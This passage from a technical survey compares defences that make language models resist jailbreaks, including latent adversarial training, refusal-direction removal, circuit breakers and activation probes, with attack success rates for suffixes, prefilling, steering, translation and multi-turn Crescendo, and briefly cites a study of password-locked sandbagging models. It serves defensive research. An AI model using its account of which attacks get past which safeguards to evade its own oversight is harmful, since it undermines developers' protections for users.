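Latent adversarial training is harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. Casper and colleagues describe it as less predictable and as sensitive to the choice of layer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the layers and the norm limit all influenced the outcome. Training became unstable when they tried to combine latent perturbations with R2D2.

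If the norm limit is too small, the search finds no perturbation that makes the model comply, and training differs little from ordinary refusal training. If it is too large, the objective can become contradictory. Suppose a harmless request $x_b$ has activations within $\varepsilon$ of those of a harmful request $x_h$. Then $\delta = f(x_b)-f(x_h)$ is an allowed perturbation, and the model must refuse at the same activations where the term for ordinary behaviour trains it to help. The later layers cannot do both, so training must move the two requests apart in the earlier layers, or the model will either give harmful answers or over-refuse. This is an instance of Christiano's first condition, that the relaxed task must remain one a model can perform.

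The distance from a harmful request to the nearest harmless one would be a sensible upper bound on $\varepsilon$, the limit on perturbation size, but it varies by request and layer. Activations of different prompts tend to lie further apart in deeper layers, so a perturbation of norm 6 can be large early in the network and modest later. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling distances to account for differences between neurons and saw no clear benefit. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant regions. They concluded that it is hard to choose $\varepsilon$ in a principled way, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying many values.

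The stated norm limit may not be what restricts the search. Assogba and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001. If they took plain gradient steps from zero, the gradient's norm would have to average at least 375 for the search to reach a norm of 6 in 16 steps. With smaller gradients, the number of steps and the learning rate would restrict the search instead. Some optimisers rescale gradients and would move further, so anyone copying a published norm also needs to copy the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps.

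The best layers to perturb also vary. Casper and colleagues settled on fairly early layers for text (layer 3 of 24 in the classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2), while Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from four layers spread evenly through the network. Perturbing the prompt's positions in very late layers gives the inner adversary little influence over the reply. After the last attention step, no more information passes from the prompt to the reply's tokens, so a perturbation there can affect only the first token of the reply. Training at such a layer could look successful only because the adversary was weak.

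Using a single fixed harmful reply for each request can cause a similar illusion. The search looks for activations that make that reply likely, and training can make it unlikely while leaving other harmful answers available. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' proof about losses computed along fixed replies points to the same weakness. The jailbreak results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale in Sheshadri and colleagues' models, since the judge counted any harmful answer as a success and the attacks still mostly failed. Using several differently worded harmful replies for each request would reduce the risk, as would using perturbations that need no target reply.

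## Choosing the directions in which to perturb activations

A perturbation has a direction as well as a size. In Llama-3 8B, the activation at each token position consists of 4,096 numbers, so a perturbation can move it in 4,096 independent directions. Training prepares the model for only the few that the developer's method picks. Targeted latent adversarial training picks them by searching for directions that make one chosen harmful reply likely.

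Such a search exposes the model to few kinds of failure. The chosen reply normally agrees to help and then answers the request, so the search finds activations that lead to plain compliance. But jailbroken models also give harmful answers in the voice of a fictional character, inside a computer program or in another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, call this problem behavioural narrowness. They add that each search returns a single perturbation, so each round of training corrects a single failure.

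The search can still find more than one direction, because it starts again as the weights change. If two separate directions both lead to the chosen reply, the search will tend to find the second once the model refuses when perturbed along the first. But it may never find a direction that leads to a different harmful reply, since the objective doesn't reward finding it.

### Removing the refusal direction

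Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method that Yu and colleagues propose, needs no search. They had found that jailbreaks tend to push activations against the refusal direction, so they remove that direction during training to imitate many jailbreaks at once. For harmful requests $x$ paired with refusals $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = -\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x,\, H(x)-R)\big] \;-\; (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x,\, H(x))\big].$$

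$H(x)$ is the request's activations at the chosen layers, $R$ is the refusal direction at each of those layers, and $p$ is the probability of removing that direction, which was 0.5. A second term trains the model to answer harmless requests helpfully, with their activations unperturbed.

Here $R$ is the full difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations, so subtracting it moves the harmful average exactly onto the harmless one. Suppose the averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), which makes $R$ equal to (4, 0). A harmful request at (6, 3) then moves to (2, 3), so its first coordinate is close to the harmless average of 1 and its second is unchanged. Setting the first coordinate to zero would give (0, 3), which goes past the harmless average. In small early experiments, Yu and colleagues saw performance drop when they zeroed the component. Activations for harmless prompts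 in Llama-3 are not near zero along this direction, so zeroing the component may produce activations that the model never normally has.

The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Its training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless requests that look risky. Unlike a targeted search, ReFAT needs no harmful replies.

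The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3 8B, averaged over three judges.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Latent adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 27.1% | 28.3% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 29.9% | 29.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

ReFAT helped most against the attack it imitates, but it also cut the success rate of refined prompts by more than half, from 69.7% to 21.8% on Mistral-7B. Latent adversarial training did better than ReFAT against optimised suffixes. The results for latent adversarial training come from a model its developers had already released, so differences in training data may explain part of either method's advantage.

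Yu and colleagues also argue that removing this direction is close to the worst possible perturbation, because refusal directions from late layers ranked near the top in a comparison with 99 random vectors. This is an easy test, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters. A comparison with directions found by gradient search would be harder.

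Some suffixes still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama-3, often by making it answer in Italian or in a colloquial variety of English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the instructions used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform, and recommend using more languages and styles. A direction averaged over one kind of prompt may poorly represent how the model refuses another kind.

### Removing it at random layers and positions

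ReFAT removes the direction from all of the chosen layers or from none. DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced, removes it from some layers and positions at random, including positions in the reply:

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,\big(\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h_t^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and $\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$ is the part of the activation $h$ along it. $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches for layer $l$ and for position $t$ within that layer, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. With $p=0.5$, the setting that worked best, the direction is removed from each position in each layer a quarter of the time. The full algorithm draws separate switches for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

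Removing the direction from the residual stream at one layer erases the refusal signal built up so far. If the next few layers happen to be unperturbed, they can write it again. The training aims to make the model rebuild its refusal after losing it, at any depth and any point in the reply.

Xie and colleagues combined this with the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening. Their openings were 20 to 25 tokens long, so DeepRefusal does need harmful replies. It used 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless conversations and 500 borderline harmless requests. Tests on Llama-3 8B separate the effects of the two components.

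| Training | Requests disguised as code | Optimised suffixes | Removing the refusal direction | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 58.8% | 62% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 46.7% | 50% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With direction removal | 5.2% | 50% | 0% | 83.7% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training on harmful openings protected against prefilling, and training with the refusal direction removed protected against code attacks and attacks that remove that direction. Neither did much on its own against optimised suffixes, but together they nearly stopped them. Across three random seeds, the suffix attack succeeded an average of 3% of the time against the full method and 50% against training on harmful openings alone, so chance does not explain the difference. To resist a suffix, the model may need to recover from the compliant opening that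 the suffix makes likely, even when its refusal signal is weakened.

Results were more mixed on other models. On Mistral-7B, requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5% before training. On Llama-2 7B, removing a new refusal direction computed from the trained model still produced harmful answers to 36.9% of requests, so a model trained to refuse without one direction can evidently still depend on another.

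Xie and colleagues computed their direction once, before training. When they recomputed it during training instead, an attack that removed the refusal direction from the finished model succeeded on 75.8% of requests. When they used a separate direction for each layer, it succeeded on 77.4%. They report that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, in which case removing them would not imitate a jailbreak. But ReFAT recomputes its directions and uses a separate one for each layer, and Yu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 10.4% for it on the same base model. The two groups used different data, judges and removal rules, so the disagreement is unresolved.

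The amount of removal also matters. Removing the refusal direction still worked on 73.5% of requests at $p=0.3$, but on only 3.3% at $p=0.5$ in that series of runs. Higher values added little protection and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

DeepRefusal also worked in languages for which it had no special training data. On Llama-3 8B, the success rate of harmful requests in Tamil, Marathi, Malayalam, French and Chinese fell from between 20% and 29% to less than 1%. The comparison is only with the original model, so ordinary refusal training on the same data might have achieved part of this reduction.

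### Choosing dimensions within the direction

The refusal direction is an average, and some of its components are more dependable than others. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, therefore remove only part of it. Their method, LATPC, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones and computes the difference in activations for each pair. It keeps the 30% of dimensions in which that difference varies least across pairs, and changes the activation to

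$$h' = h - \lambda\, M \odot \bar D .$$

$\bar D$ is the average difference, $M$ has a 1 for each dimension kept and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The strength $\lambda$ was 0.6.

For example, suppose the differences for four pairs are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in one dimension and 3, −1, 4 and −2 in another. Both average 1, but the variances are 0.005 and 6.5. LATPC would favour the first dimension, where every harmful request differs from its partner by about the same amount. But a dimension whose difference is always close to zero also has low variance, and removing it changes nothing. Ranking dimensions by the squared average divided by the variance would avoid this.

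LATPC recomputes the differences at each step from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. It trains on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless ones and 128 borderline ones. In tests by Yi and colleagues, altering the residual stream after a layer made the original model answer 38.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while altering only the attention output made it answer 6.8%. Altering the stream probably had more effect because it holds everything that earlier layers contributed.

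LATPC withstood an adaptive attack on HarmBench much better than ReFAT did, but most of the gain came from something other than its choice of dimensions. The attack succeeded on 91.8% of requests to Llama-3 8B with neither method applied, 88.1% after ReFAT and 13.8% after LATPC. But LATPC also includes a calibration step, which runs while the model is in use and moves some activations towards those of harmless requests to reduce over-refusal. Without this step, the attack succeeded on 67.9% of requests. On AdvBench, another test set, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests even with the calibration step, compared with 65% for ReFAT.

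The results on Mistral-7B are better evidence for the selection itself. The attack succeeded on 96.9% of requests after ReFAT and on 10.7% after LATPC without calibration. However, the uncalibrated LATPC model also refused 83.1% of borderline harmless requests, so some of its safety came from refusing indiscriminately.

### Searching for many directions at once

All three methods depend on knowing how the model represents refusal. Chen and colleagues instead search for directions that change the model's behaviour, without specifying what the change should be. They search for $K$ directions together, 64 in the main experiments, and judge each by its effect ten layers later. They measure the effect at a deeper layer because earlier studies suggested that shallow layers mostly represent what a text means, while deeper ones represent what the model will do in response.

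A round of training goes as follows.

1. Choose $K$ random vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of length one, all perpendicular to each other.
2. Run a small batch of harmful requests (eight in the experiments) with each vector added at every token position in layer 10, so that $h_{10}' = h_{10} + \lambda v_k$.
3. At layer 20, record how far the activations have moved from their usual values. The average movement over the batch is the shift $c_k$.
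4. Place the shifts side by side as the columns of a matrix $C = [c_1,\dots,c_K]$, and adjust the vectors to increase its nuclear norm $\lVert C\rVert_*$. Ten such adjustments complete the search.
5. Hold the vectors fixed and train the model to refuse harmful requests with any of them added. A second term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, again with the vectors added.

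Averaging over the batch favours directions that affect different requests in the same way. If $v_k$ moves one request's activations by (2, 0) and another's by (−2, 0), the average shift is zero and adds nothing to the objective. If it moves both by (2, 0), the average shift is (2, 0).

The training data contained 1,000 plain harmful requests with refusals as the desired replies, 1,000 ordinary conversations, and 1,000 borderline harmless requests. It contained no harmful replies or jailbreaks.

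### Why the nuclear norm rewards large and different shifts

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Two columns are enough to show what it rewards. Let their lengths be $a$ and $b$ and the angle between them $\varphi$. Then

$$C^{\top}C = \begin{pmatrix} a^2 & ab\cos\varphi \\ ab\cos\varphi & b^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

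The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squared singular values $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. Their sum is the trace, $a^2+b^2$, and their product is the determinant, $a^2b^2\sin^2\varphi$. Therefore

$$\lVert C\rVert_* = \sigma_1+\sigma_2 = \sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\,\lvert\sin\varphi\rvert}\,.$$

| Lengths of the two shifts | Angle between them | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0° | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 60° | 6.77 |
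| 3 and 4 | 90° | 7 |
| 6 and 8 | 0° | 10 |

The norm grows with the lengths of the shifts if the angle between them is fixed, and for fixed lengths it is greatest when the shifts are perpendicular. A simpler measure of size, the Frobenius norm $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, would be 5 in each of the first three rows, so it would not reward shifts for pointing in different directions.

The last row shows that a high nuclear norm does not guarantee variety. Doubling two identical shifts raises the norm more than making them perpendicular does, so a search can raise it by strengthening many copies of one effect instead of finding different effects. The norm is also the same for exactly opposite shifts as for identical ones of the same sizes, because $\sin 180°$ is zero, like $\sin 0°$, although one of the opposite shifts might produce compliance and the other refusal.

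Whether the shifts stay different therefore has to be measured. Chen and colleagues use the effective rank, $\lVert C\rVert_*^2 / \lVert C\rVert_F^2$, which is 1 if all the shifts lie along one line and $K$ if they are perpendicular and equally long. They prove that a gradient step applied directly to $C$ never lowers the effective rank. The proof does not cover the real search, where the gradient step changes the vectors at layer 10, which affect $C$ only through ten layers of the network.

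### Measuring the variety of harmful replies

Different activations need not lead to different behaviour, so Chen and colleagues also measured the replies. They used semantic entropy, which other researchers had developed to measure how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer. The method groups replies with similar meanings and computes

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m ,$$

where $p_m$ is the share of replies in group $m$. If 64 directions all produce the same kind of reply, $H$ is zero, however differently those replies are worded. If the replies fall equally into four groups, $H$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

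The following figures come from one search with 64 directions. The entropy covers only replies that a judge rated as harmful.

| Adjustments made | Effective rank | Harmful replies | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.4 | 17% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 42.8 | 68% | 0.62 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67% | 0.70 |

The initial random vectors produced shifts in many directions, but few of these shifts led to harmful replies. The first adjustment made the shifts stronger and more alike, which is consistent with the last row of the nuclear-norm table. Later adjustments restored much of the variety while keeping the harmful effect. Some of the final directions tended to produce role-play, while others tended to produce code, answers in another language, or plain compliance.

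Even so, the variety was modest. If the entropy was computed with natural logarithms, a value of 0.70 corresponds to about two equally common kinds of harmful reply per request, from 64 directions. The value also depends on how similar two replies must be to count as one group. Entropy rose during a search, which supports the idea behind the method, but the figures do not compare the method with a search for one fixed reply.

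Entropy alone can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues raised $\lambda$ above 15 on Qwen2.5-7B, the replies became more varied but less harmful on average. Very strong perturbations probably push the model towards incoherent text, which is highly varied but teaches it little about refusal. Counting only harmful replies, as in the table, reduces this problem.

### Tests of the target-free method

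The clearest gain was against harmful requests disguised as code. The StrongREJECT judge scores how harmful and useful an answer is, which the paper reports on a scale from 0 to 100. Across Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, the original models scored between 22 and 26 on this attack. Versions trained with targeted latent adversarial training, ReFAT, DeepRefusal or DAT scored between 18 and 23, and those trained with the target-free method scored between 6 and 9. Some of the learned directions produced code, so this is what one would expect if varied directions help.

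The difference was smaller for translated requests, which the earlier methods already handled fairly well. On Qwen2.5-7B, they reduced the score from 15.8 to about 6, and the target-free method reduced it to 3.7. On Llama-3, the target-free method did slightly worse than two of the earlier methods against one attack in which another language model writes the prompts.

Resistance to one disguised attack is weak evidence of resistance to another of the same general kind. Xie and colleagues reported that one code-based attack on Llama-3 with DeepRefusal succeeded 0.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested a different code-based attack and found that DeepRefusal lowered its score only from 22.3 to 19.1.

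Chen and colleagues tested whether variety causes the improvement by training Qwen2.5-7B in four ways: with no perturbation, with one direction aimed at a fixed reply, with 512 target-free directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. Training without perturbations fitted the refusal data fastest but left the model most vulnerable, and the single targeted direction helped only partly. Training with the 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, as measured by the StrongREJECT score and by how reliably the model refused when the researchers added any of the 512 directions.

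Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage of different behaviours, rather than the number of directions, makes the model robust. Their experiment shows that most of the 512 directions were unnecessary, but not that the remaining 64 had to be dissimilar, because 64 chosen at random might have done as well. Comparing the 64 most dissimilar directions with 64 similar ones would separate the effect of variety from that of number. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues varied $K$ from 16 to 512. Most of the improvement in robustness came between 16 and 64, and beyond that the gains levelled off while over-refusal rose slightly.

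Batch size and the strength $\lambda$ also worked best at intermediate values. Batches of eight requests worked better than smaller ones, which gave directions that suited only a few requests, and better than batches of 32, for which strong shared directions were hard to find. The best $\lambda$ on Qwen2.5-7B was 15, but the settings listed for Llama-3 and Mistral use 1.5, so a developer cannot copy a value from one model to another without checking it.

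### Straight directions and curved regions

Chen and colleagues note that their method, like other latent adversarial training, moves an activation in a straight line by adding a vector, and that a finite set of vectors reaches only activations near the starting point. They expect the activations that real jailbreaks produce to lie on a complicated curved surface, which straight-line moves cannot fully follow.

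Suppose, as a simplified example, that prompts can produce only activations on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, and that training starts from (1, 0). Moving by 0.1 along the tangent gives (1, 0.1), which is only 0.005 from the circle, but moving by 1 gives (1, 1), which is 0.41 from it. Larger perturbations along the tangent get further from the starting point, but they also train the model on states further from any that a prompt can produce. No straight line from (1, 0) passes close to every point on the upper half of the circle.

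A fixed vector is also the same for every request and position, whereas the change a real prompt causes depends on both. Targeted search does better here because it finds a separate perturbation for each request. As a next step, Chen and colleagues suggest perturbations that adapt to the input, which would combine that flexibility with their wider search.

### Perturbing statements about personality

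*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) relies least on known failures, because its training data contains no harmful requests. It trained models on 66 short statements about character, mostly of the kind psychologists use in questionnaires. The model had to agree with 45 desirable statements and disagree with 21 undesirable ones. As before, the search perturbs activations to make the wrong response likely, and training restores the right one. The hope is that a model represents good character and avoidance of harm in related ways, so that stabilising the first also stabilises the second.

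The usual argument for latent adversarial training does not support this hope, because it covers only prompts whose activations are similar to those in training. A harmful request is unlikely to have activations close to those of a statement about being untidy or easily upset. Any protection must therefore come from how the model generalises, and only experiments can show how much protection that provides.

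The first experiments looked promising on Llama-3 8B. Attack success fell from 17% to 5% for direct harmful requests, from 27% to zero for optimised suffixes and from 25% to 3% for prompts refined by another model. On Llama-2 7B, the version that preserved general ability hardly helped, reducing the success of optimised suffixes only from 40% to 34%. Le and colleagues tried many combinations of data, instructions and training length, and kept the one with the lowest attack success among those that lost at most 2% on MMLU. Choosing a version this way makes its results look better than they would on new attacks.

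They also tested Llama-3 on six other collections of harmful requests, where the average error rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. This is their main evidence that refusal generalised, but it is weak because they compared the trained model only with the original, not with one given ordinary refusal training or latent adversarial training on harmful requests. The trained model also refused 97.3% of harmless requests designed to look harmful, so it may simply have become reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects.

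*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, makes a stronger case. The researchers trained the model to disagree with 66 undesirable statements, such as "I insult people". After 30 training steps on Qwen3-8B, direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak had success rates at or near zero, averaged over eight runs. The model refused 66% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 53% before training and 99% after latent adversarial training on harmful requests. A general rise in refusals therefore cannot explain all of the improvement.

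Merzouk and colleagues also checked whether the instructions accompanying each statement could have introduced refusal training. These instructions allowed the model to decline to answer and gave it a stock sentence for doing so. When they removed that permission, direct harmful requests still succeeded only 4% of the time.

The results on Mistral-7B are harder to interpret. After eight training steps with settings reused from Qwen3-8B, requests with optimised suffixes succeeded only 3% of the time, but direct requests still succeeded 33% of the time. Part of the training's effect may therefore be that the model responds differently to unusual text, rather than that it recognises harm better.

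The role of personality is uncertain too. When Merzouk and colleagues reversed the desired responses, shuffled them or used traits unrelated to safety, attack success could still fall below 5%, though the models lost much more of their general ability. This suggests that latent perturbations can suppress harmful answers whatever the statements are about, and that suitable statements mainly limit the loss of general ability. On Llama-3, however, Le and colleagues had found that reversing the responses raised one attack's success rate to 38%, from 26% for the original model. The two experiments used different models, statements and lengths of training.

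Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the model's refusal direction with the direction it learns for disagreement. If the two are nearly the same, the method is an indirect way of strengthening refusal. Running the same procedure on 66 harmful requests paired with refusals would provide a behavioural test. Without this test, the experiments show that a model can become safer from very little data, but not that statements about personality are better training data than a few harmful requests.

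## Circuit breakers

A successful jailbreak ends in a harmful reply, however unusual the prompt. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on the internal states that accompany harmful replies, instead of collecting unusual prompts or searching for perturbations. They call the result a circuit breaker because it interrupts the computation that produces the reply.

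Their bet is that these states depend mostly on the reply. Let $h_t(x,\tilde y)$ be the activation at token $t$ of a harmful reply $\tilde y$ that follows a prompt $x$. If a jailbreak $x'$ leads to the same reply, the bet is that

$$h_t(x',\tilde y)\approx h_t(x,\tilde y).$$

Where this holds, training that disrupts the reply after $x$ also disrupts it after $x'$, even if $x'$ is in a language or format that the developer never considered. The developer then needs a good collection of harmful replies but doesn't need any jailbreaks.

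Longer replies also make a circuit breaker harder to evade. Refusal training that affects only the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found, leaves an attacker one obstacle to get past. A circuit breaker can act at any later token, so the attacker has to avoid triggering it throughout the reply.

The model need not refuse when the circuit breaker acts. It often writes nonsense instead, which lowers the attack success rate without raising coverage.

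### Representation rerouting

The main technique that Zou and colleagues tested is representation rerouting. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original.

1. Build a harmful set. The researchers had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and harmful replies, and discarded any that closely resembled the test requests. A model that already refuses well may not enter a harmful state when it reads a harmful request, so they also recommend including harmful replies with the request removed.
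2. Build a retain set of text that should keep its usual activations. It contained ordinary conversations from UltraChat and harmless requests that look harmful from XSTest, a collection that other researchers use to measure over-refusal. For Llama-3, it also contained refusals of harmful requests.
3. Freeze one copy of the model and add a LoRA adapter to the other, in layers 0 to 20.
4. Run a batch from each set through both copies and record the activations. The rerouting loss applies at layers 10 and 20, to the tokens of both the request and the reply.
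5. Update the adapter to turn the harmful activations away from their original direction while keeping the retained ones where they were.

With $h_0$ for the frozen copy's activations and $h_\theta$ for those of the model in training, the losses on a harmful example $x_s$ and a retained example $x_r$ are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\,h_\theta(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

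The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r .$$

For Llama-3 8B, $\alpha$ was 10, so the weight on rerouting starts near 10 and falls to 5, while the weight on retention rises from near 0 to 5. The early steps mainly disrupt harmful states, and the later ones increasingly repair any damage to ordinary states. Training took 150 steps with batches of 16, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. It takes much less compute than latent adversarial training because it has no inner adversary.

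### The cosine loss in two dimensions

Suppose the frozen model's activation at some token of a harmful reply is (3, 4), which has length 5. The table shows the rerouting loss for several possible activations of the trained model at the same token.

| Trained model's activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (8, −6) | 0 | 0 |
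| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the dot product is 3×5 + 4×0 = 15, and dividing by the two lengths gives 15/25 = 0.6. Training rotates the activation until it is perpendicular to the original and then stops, since the loss cannot fall below zero. Rotating it further, to (−3, −4), would not lower the loss.

The loss does not depend on length, so (4, −3) and (8, −6) are equally good. This fits Zou and colleagues' observation that activations often became much longer once the circuit breaker acted, although training did not reward greater length. The loss also does not specify which perpendicular direction to take. A 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent ones, and most of them probably mean nothing to the later layers, which would explain why the model produces nonsense.

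Harmful content can remain even when the loss is zero. If later layers read that content from the first coordinate alone, (4, −3) contains more of it than the original (3, 4). The loss constrains the activation as a whole, so whether rerouting removes the information that matters is an empirical question.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) gives evidence that rerouting blocks an ability without erasing it. The experiment used models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, a fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability before rerouting and none afterward. But with the password, the rerouted model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's.

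Zou and colleagues also tried training harmful activations towards random targets. On Llama-3, training with a single fixed random vector failed to converge. Choosing a new random vector with positive entries at each step worked, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded less often with the fixed vector than with the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but the model scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following (7.1 against 7.5 out of 10).

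### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on harmful requests from HarmBench. They scored the responses with HarmBench's classifier and checked its labels by hand. The table gives attack success rates for some of the attacks, but the averages cover nine attacks and the plain requests.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | With circuit breaker | Mistral-7B | With circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
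| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Optimised suffixes | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Translation | 19.3% | 3.5% | 34.1% | 7.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Optimised embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Steering | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

The fall is largest for prefilling, as expected, because a prefilled reply puts the model directly into the states that training disrupted. Attacks on R2D2, the model trained against optimised suffixes, succeeded 31.7% of the time on average. Suffix attacks succeeded less often on R2D2 (7.8%) than on the Mistral circuit breaker, but prefilling still worked on R2D2 46.9% of the time. Circuit breakers hardly changed general ability, with Llama-3's MT-Bench score going from 8.05 to 8.00.

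The training data did not include the attacks, but the developers chose their settings using attack examples from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks were not entirely new to them. The translation figures are also weak evidence about low-resource languages. The original Llama-3 gave harmful answers to an average of only 10.4% of requests in Zulu and Guarani, a lower rate than in Mandarin or Italian, possibly because it could not write a useful answer in Zulu or Guarani.

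The steering result looks far better than the 91% that Mishra and colleagues measured on a latently trained Llama-3 8B, but their cruder judge would have counted a circuit breaker's nonsense output as a successful attack. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* notes that Schwinn and Geisler (2024) broke circuit breakers with a stronger version of the optimised-embedding attack, so the 9.6% greatly understates what someone with the weights can achieve.

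Rerouting also worked for image inputs and agents. When attacked with optimised images, a version of Mistral that accepts images gave harmful answers to 91.0% of requests before training and 14.3% after. For an agent based on Llama-3, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. When they forced the agent to begin its reply with the relevant function call, it complied with 82% before training and 14% after.

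### How the training set shapes the result

The choice of examples matters about as much as the loss. On Llama-3, adding to the harmful set examples that bypass the model's existing refusals cut average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set cut it further, to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.7. Without those refusals, rerouting can disturb the states in which the model normally declines a request.

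Zou and colleagues also divided the harmful set into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each Llama-3 model resisted attacks well in its own category, and its resistance in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities generalized better to other categories than training on cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral.

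This is an early sign that the harmful set, like a set of training prompts, has limited coverage. Circuit breaking requires developers to choose which harmful replies to cover rather than which prompts. That is probably easier, because they can list kinds of harm more readily than ways to disguise a harmful request. But a harmful reply may still get through if it resembles nothing in the set, or if the text before it changes its activations enough.

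Some content is also harmful only when certain people use it. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to material that a model should never produce. This excludes much of biology and computer security, where the same paragraph can help a student or an attacker.

### Detecting harmful states instead of changing them

If harmful states are recognisable, a developer could monitor for them without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, on the same harmful and retain sets. If the probe flagged any token of a reply, the whole reply was replaced with a refusal. They set the probe's threshold so that it stopped about as many ordinary conversations as the circuit breaker did (6.2% for Llama-3 and 3.4% to 3.6% for Mistral).

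| Defence | Llama-3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Representation rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

These figures are averages over plain requests and four attacks. Rerouting did best, but probes achieved most of the same reduction. On Mistral, the neural-network probe beat rerouting against both manually written jailbreaks and optimised embeddings. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from detecting or disrupting harmful states throughout the reply.

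The comparison is biased in the probes' favour because the attacks did not try to evade them. An attacker who knew about a probe could look for prompts that produce a harmful reply while keeping the probe's score low. Someone who downloads an open model can also leave the probe out, whereas rerouting is part of the weights. The developer of a closed model can use both probes and rerouting.

### Conversations that stay in the benign region

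Zou and colleagues worked only on single-turn attacks, in which one message makes the whole request. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 8B on Crescendo, an attack that works toward a harmful goal over several innocuous-looking messages. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, they report that an automated version of Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, compared with 64.2% on the original model. With at most 200 attempts per model, that ten-point difference is only about twice its standard error, so the circuit breaker may have helped very little.

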